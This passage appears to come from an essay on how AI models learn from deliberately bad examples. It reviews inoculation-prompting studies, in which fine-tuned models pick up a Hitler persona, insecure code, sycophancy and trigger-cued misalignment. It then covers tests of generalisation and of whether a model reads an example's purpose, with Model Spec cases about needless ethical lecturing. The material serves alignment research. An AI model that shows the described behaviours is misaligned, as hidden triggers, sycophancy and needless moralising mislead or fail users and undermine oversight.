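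Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those 90. They then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In nine of ten runs, this nearly eliminated the behaviour when the instruction was absent, but the rate was close to 100% when it was present. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the behaviour in many cases. When the training instruction was worded differently, only prompts very similar to it triggered the behaviour.

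The similarity of a prompt's wording to the training instruction only partly predicts whether the prompt will bring out the bad behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated a small model against five kinds of harmful advice. The model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no added prompt and 48.1% with the training instruction. Across many prompts, the misalignment rate correlated at 0.67 with the similarity of the prompt's text to the instruction, and at 0.89 with the similarity of the model's internal state to its state during training. For capital letters, the correlations were −0.24 and 0.90. Razin and colleagues likewise found that internal representations predicted trouble with preference pairs better than wording did.

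Training a model on its own answers somewhat reduces later misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When later prompted with the training instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them.

Some of the protection may come simply from using a fixed prompt in training and a different one afterwards. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that in several set-ups, irrelevant prompts also suppressed traits, including good ones. When the researchers used thousands of rewordings of the inoculation instruction instead of a single wording, the good traits often came back, and usually some of the bad ones did too. Grant and colleagues found that neutral and random prompts left about 95% or more of the "evil" trait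 in place, so this effect evidently depends on the set-up. They too found that a single instruction protected better than several, but the single instruction also stopped the model from learning a harmless habit in the same data.

### Newer versions of the method

With ordinary inoculation, every training example contains the instruction, so the model is never trained on how to answer without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small set of clean examples, which show the good trait without the bad one, with varied ordinary prompts, including some that forbid the bad trait. The other examples keep the inoculation instruction. The clean examples make up 5% of the data, but repetition raises their share of training to 25%.

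In all six set-ups, models trained with this *stratified* version showed less of the bad trait unprompted than models trained with ordinary inoculation, and on average they kept more of the good trait. Repetition alone doesn't explain the improvement, because ordinary inoculation with the same repeated examples did less well. Putting bad examples in the clean set by mistake made models show much more of the bad trait, while putting clean examples among the inoculated ones did little harm. A developer should therefore leave doubtful examples out of the clean set.

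The model still shows the bad trait if someone asks for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this effect by replacing some of the bad answers that followed the instruction with clean ones. Replacing half roughly halved the trait.

Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. They train one adapter to produce the bad trait, freeze it, train a second on the mixed data, and then discard the first. This can work even when no instruction would produce the trait. In one test, the training answers were in French, disguised with a letter-shifting code that the model couldn't use on request. With the adapters, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the code. Ordinary inoculation failed to prevent it from learning the code.

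Across nine set-ups, the basic adapter suppressed bad traits strongly and created fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting, but the model kept less of the good traits. Versions that adjusted the adapter's strength kept more of the good traits but had more unexpected triggers. The results were too uncertain to say how much better any version was on average.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses an invented word as the instruction, then removes it from the model's vocabulary so that no user can type it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method and found that every cue resembling the training prompt increased misalignment even without the special word, including a sentence that only told the model it was in "quarantine mode".

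### How close this is to explaining away

Several of these papers say that the instruction "explains away" the bad behaviour. In Bayesian reasoning, *explaining away* means that evidence for one cause of an event makes another cause less likely. Wet grass suggests rain, but less so once you learn that someone left the sprinkler on.

Suppose you are judging an assistant from its code, and you think there is a 1% chance that it is malicious. When nobody asks for insecure code, a malicious assistant writes it 90% of the time and an ordinary one 5% of the time. When a user does ask for it, both write it 90% of the time. Your belief that the assistant is malicious would change like this:

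| Insecure answers seen | Nobody asked for them | A user asked for them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The request explains the code, so the code is no evidence about the assistant's character. The same reasoning is a good guide to which instructions work. An instruction has to make the bad behaviour more likely, as the request does here, and stronger instructions generally protect better. Whether an instruction explains the behaviour also depends on what the learner already knows, as it did with Alice and German.

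The comparison is much weaker as a description of what the model has learned. In the table, the request leaves the belief at 1%, so a later conversation about a class should not cause concern, but the educational GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers in such conversations. A Bayesian observer also would not expect "Never adopt any unexpected characters" to bring out an unexpected character. Irrelevant prompts can suppress a trait even though they contain no explanation.

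Sometimes a single word in an instruction seems to matter more than how well the instruction explains the behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a model on lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to love owls, and the trained model began to name owls as its favourite animal more often. In preliminary tests, an instruction to hate owls prevented this, even though it is a poor explanation for loving them, but an instruction to love birds did not prevent it.

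Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the training answers more probable, and it has no separate step that works out why someone wrote them. An instruction that predicts the answer leaves a smaller error to correct, so fine-tuning may produce some of the same results as Bayesian reasoning. But the weights still change, and the changes can affect prompts that share a word, format or internal feature with the training data.

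### Producing a fault and observing one

Someone who sees insecure code marked as a bad example should become less likely to write it. Inoculation doesn't have this effect on a model, because the model is still trained to write that code, whatever purpose the request gives. When Tan and colleagues removed the instruction, their models still wrote highly insecure code on tasks like those in training. The instruction had prevented the broader misalignment but hadn't taught the models to avoid writing insecure code.

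A developer who wants the model to learn as an observer could put the bad code in the request, where the model reads it, and train the model on an answer that identifies the security hole. Wichers and colleagues included a comparison of this kind in their work on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In its training examples, the assistant corrects the user's mistake.

A model can stop agreeing with a false claim without being able to correct it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested this with questions about the greatest common divisor of two numbers, designed so that models couldn't rely on shortcuts. A good answer had to reject the user's wrong number and give the right one, and models trained with inoculation prompting rarely did both.

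## Testing whether the learner read the example as meant

A learner can judge an example correctly and still draw the wrong lesson from it. If the purchasing assistant rejects the 520-dollar chair in December, the reason may be the price, the month or the fact that it is furniture. OpenAI warns that its own models can have the same problem, giving the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then making mistakes in new situations.

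A teacher can find out more by asking about cases the learner hasn't seen. If the learner is a language model, each question should go into a new conversation that starts with the same example, so that earlier questions don't provide clues. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so it helps to ask each question several times.

### Did it find the fault?

To check this, the teacher changes one feature of the bad example at a time, as Winston's teacher did with the arches, and notes which changes alter the verdict. Suppose the manager chose the chair to show that the limit is 500 dollars. Three variations on it are enough to separate five things the assistant might have learned:

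| What the assistant learned | 480-dollar chair, December | 520-dollar chair, June | 480-dollar chair, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing over 500 dollars | accept | reject | accept |
| No orders in December | reject | accept | accept |
| Both of these rules | reject | reject | accept |
| No December orders over 500 dollars | accept | accept | accept |
| No furniture | reject | reject | reject |

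Only the first row is a pass. The last column is needed because an assistant that learned two rules and an assistant that learned to ban furniture both reject the first two orders. Their answers differ only when the price and the month change together.

The teacher should also make some changes that don't matter, such as writing the date in a different format. If the verdict changes then too, the learner has failed the test. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that rewording questions without changing their meaning affected the scores of the 23 language models it tested.

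Researchers who study language software have used this kind of test for years. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to rewrite film reviews so that a negative review became positive or the reverse, without any unnecessary changes. One worker turned a sports film's "worst" scene into its "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. A small neural network then had to tell positive reviews from negative ones:

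| Reviews used in training | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

Guessing would get about 50%, so the network trained on the original reviews had learned little that worked on the rewritten ones. Part of the problem was that some genres had more positive reviews than others. Training on both versions removed genre as a clue, because each film now had a good review and a bad one.

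Kaushik and colleagues also gave many of the reviews to two workers, and the places they changed overlapped by only about 26%, or 16% for the longest reviews. There are evidently many ways to repair a long bad example, so a single corrected version may not show the learner which part was wrong.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make the changes instead, for ten existing tests. A *contrast set* is a group of cases very similar to an original case but usually with a different right answer. In one set, the original statement is that two chow dogs are face to face in a photograph, and the variations change the dogs to cats or the number to three. A model gets credit for *consistency* only if it answers the original and all its variations correctly. If an original and a variation have different right answers,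 a model that ignores the difference between them gives both the same answer, so it gets half the cases right but none of the pairs.

The models did worse on the contrast sets in all ten tests:

| Task | Score on original cases | Score on changed cases | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Checking statements about photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Answering questions that need arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
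| Working out which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The changed cases weren't much harder for people. Gardner and colleagues tried four of the tests themselves, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the changed cases. They point out that a contrast set can show that a model has the wrong rule but can't prove that it has the right one, because nobody can write out every similar case.

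Those models are very weak by current standards. For a more recent test, in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote pairs of sentences in a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 of the pairs, one sentence applies a slur to a woman and the other repeats the slur to say that using it is wrong. A learner needs to make the same distinction to recognise a deliberately bad example. The best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of these sentences correctly, but got both sentences right in only 82% of the pairs.

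A leading language model got everything right, which Yadav and Bhardwaj call an "author-model ceiling." They provide software for more independent tests. The sentences are also short and follow fixed patterns, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on longer or messier text.

They also found a case where a learner could succeed for the wrong reason. In an existing set of 500 comments, someone had replaced the offensive words with tags. A rule that labelled a comment misogynistic whenever it contained a tag was right every time. Similarly, if a clerk removes the buyer's name from every rejected order in the purchasing records, the assistant might learn to reject orders without a name.

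### How far did it extend the lesson?

Here the teacher keeps the fault the same and varies how serious it is. In the petty cash example, the assistant knows that the limit is between 1 and 9 dollars and sees a rejected purchase of 4 dollars. The teacher then asks about every amount from 1 to 10 dollars.

If the assistant approves a purchase of 5 dollars, it has read the example as permitting too much, because any limit that forbids 4 dollars also forbids 5. If it refuses a purchase of 1 dollar, it has read the example as forbidding too much, because every possible limit allows 1 dollar. The answers for 2 and 3 dollars are harder to mark. If a script picked the record at random, the chance that 3 dollars is allowed is only one in three, so refusing is reasonable even if the limit turns out to be 3.

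The teacher should ask the assistant how likely each purchase is to be allowed, as well as whether it would make the purchase, because an assistant that expects a large penalty for mistakes may hold back even if it understood the example.

A test should also count the two kinds of error separately, because overall accuracy can hide one of them. If the limit is 3 dollars, an assistant that refuses all ten purchases is 70% accurate, even though it wrongly refuses the three it is allowed to make.

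Language models have made both kinds of error with good examples. In the *number game*, a player sees a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and has to say which other numbers follow it. After seeing 93, 43, 83 and 53, people tend to think the rule is "ends in 3". "Odd numbers" fits too, but under strong sampling, four odd numbers all ending in 3 would be a suspicious coincidence.

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) found that five models mostly missed such coincidences when asked a plain question. Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of the numbers it was asked about, while people accepted 24%. GPT-4o's answers became very similar to people's when the prompt listed the properties of each number, such as "even" or "a perfect square". GPT-4o could already identify nearly all of these properties, but apparently didn't use them unless the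 prompt listed them.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found the opposite error in o1-mini. After seeing one number as an example, the model accepted little except that number, while people also accepted nearby numbers and some that fitted a simple rule. With four examples, it came about as close as people did to an ideal Bayesian learner.

Bazigaran and Sohn found that o1-mini's answers best matched those of a learner that ignores its prior and picks whichever rule makes the examples most probable. This would explain the narrow answers, because a random draw is most likely to produce 43 if the rule allows only 43.

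A model that barely generalises will permit too little when it learns from a good example and too much when it learns from a bad one. After seeing the rejected 4-dollar purchase, it might refuse to spend exactly 4 dollars but still spend 5. Both studies used only good examples, and all these models are now old, so a teacher would need to test the assistant directly.

### Did it use the reason for the example?

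To test this, the teacher keeps the example and the questions the same and changes only the explanation of how the example was chosen, as in the experiment with the face-down cards. The teacher could write in one version of the prompt that a script picked the record at random, and in the other that the manager knows the limit and picked the record to help the assistant work it out.

A single comparison isn't enough, because hearing about a helpful manager might just make the assistant more willing to say yes. The teacher can guard against this by including an accepted purchase. If the manager only mildly prefers better examples ($\alpha = 1$), the chances should be:

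| Example and question | A script picked it | The manager picked it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 dollars rejected: is 3 allowed? | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 4 dollars accepted: is 5 allowed? | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The manager's choice should make the assistant more confident about spending 3 dollars in the first case and less confident about spending 5 in the second. The assistant fails the test if its answers are the same whoever picked the record, or if both answers move in the same direction. The size of the change matters less, because it depends on how careful the assistant thinks the manager was in choosing.

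In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a related test with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a picture, and could then revise its estimate after seeing another player's number. The prompt described this number either as advice or as the other player's real answer, which the model had secretly seen.

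Both models moved further towards an answer they saw secretly than towards one given as advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed. This is not quite the test described above, because the other player could give advice that differed from its real answer, so the number wasn't always the same in the two cases.

In a second experiment, the models judged recommendations from 16 speakers who differed in how close they were to the listener and what they stood to gain. Wu and colleagues compared the results with a model in which a speaker wants the listener to take the action $a$ with the highest value of

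$$R(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

Here $R_L$ is the listener's reward, $R_S$ is the speaker's reward and $\lambda$ is how much the speaker cares about the listener. The speaker only wants to help at $\lambda = 1, like the ideal teacher in helpful sampling, and is purely selfish at $\lambda = 0$. A rational listener should trust a recommendation less if $\lambda$ is low and the speaker has something to gain.

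GPT-4o's judgements correlated with this model at 0.91, and those of three other large models at 0.79 to 0.88. Models trained to reason at length did worse, with correlations of 0.72 for o3-mini, 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

The correlations fell below 0.2 when three of the large models judged products from 300 real sponsored segments in YouTube videos. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives significantly improved the fit in 8 of 12 set-ups, but the highest correlation was only 0.31. The fit was better for short segments than for long ones, so the extra material may have interfered with the models' judgments. An assistant that passes a test with one record and one sentence about the manager might still miss her reason in a long email.

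Models may also be too generous about people's motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared the motives that people gave in a scenario with those given by Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, and found that the models reported less malice and more virtue. A learner with this tendency could be slow to suspect a teacher who picks examples to mislead it.

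The account of how someone chose the example could be false. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) found that claims AI agents couldn't check, such as a citation or a credential, swayed them more than forceful wording did. Agents that readily accepted a correct objection also tended to give up correct answers, and changing the prompt mainly changed how readily they gave way in general. In a further version of the test, an employee who wants a refund could therefore say that the manager picked the record. The assistant should give that statement less weight than if it came from the manager.

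In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026), most of the models tested chose what to teach much as an ideal Bayesian teacher would. This is some evidence that models can choose examples well, but a model could do that and still misinterpret someone else's examples.

### What the explanation adds to a pair

Published guidelines for AI behaviour contain real examples that can be used to test a learner. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, shows a good and a bad reply to a user who wants help starting a tobacco company. The good reply starts on the business plan, while the bad one starts with ethical questions. OpenAI labels the fault as "Emphasizes needing to ethically justify starting a tobacco company" and places the pair in a section called "Assume best intentions".

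Without the label and the section title, a reader could draw several lessons from the pair:

| Possible lesson | What the explanation settles |
|---|---|
| Don't ask questions before starting the plan | This isn't the fault, which concerns ethical justification |
| Don't make users justify a legal business | This is the closest match |
| Never mention ethics | Still open, because the label objects to emphasising a need for justification |
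| Help with any business at all | Still open, but other rules in the Model Spec set limits |

A developer could test the first of these with a reply that begins by asking about the user's budget. A model that has understood the label shouldn't treat that question as the same violation. It should still object to a reply that gives the full plan and then insists that the user defend the idea morally.

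To test how broadly the model applies the lesson, the developer could replace the tobacco company in turn with a bakery, a brewery and a business that sells cigarettes to children. The model should help with the first two without asking the user to defend the business morally. Selling cigarettes to children is illegal in many countries, and the Model Spec has separate rules against helping people break the law.

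A bakery would have been enough to show that the plan should come first, so the writers probably chose tobacco because many people disapprove of it. If this pair is close to a boundary, as many of OpenAI's examples are meant to be, a reader has some reason to expect different treatment for a more harmful business. Similarly, if a manager chooses a 4-dollar purchase as an example of what is accepted, that is evidence against a limit much higher than 4 dollars.

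That inference is weaker if the examples are easier than OpenAI intends. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blog post about the 2025 version, criticizes the examples for often being "most convenient world" examples, which usually means cases whose details happen to remove the hardest part of the choice.

The developer could test whether a model uses the explanation of an example's purpose by moving the same pair to a section on writing style. OpenAI wants its examples to demonstrate good tone and style as well as the main principle, so the pair could appear there. With the original label removed, a reader should pay more attention to the good reply's structure and directness, and less to the bad reply's ethical questions. A model that draws exactly the same lesson in both places isn't using the explanation.

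OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an evaluation that tries to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. This is a sensible way to find rules that a model breaks, but it leaves little room for several variations on each example, so a model could pass a question about a tobacco company and still lecture someone who wants to open a brewery.
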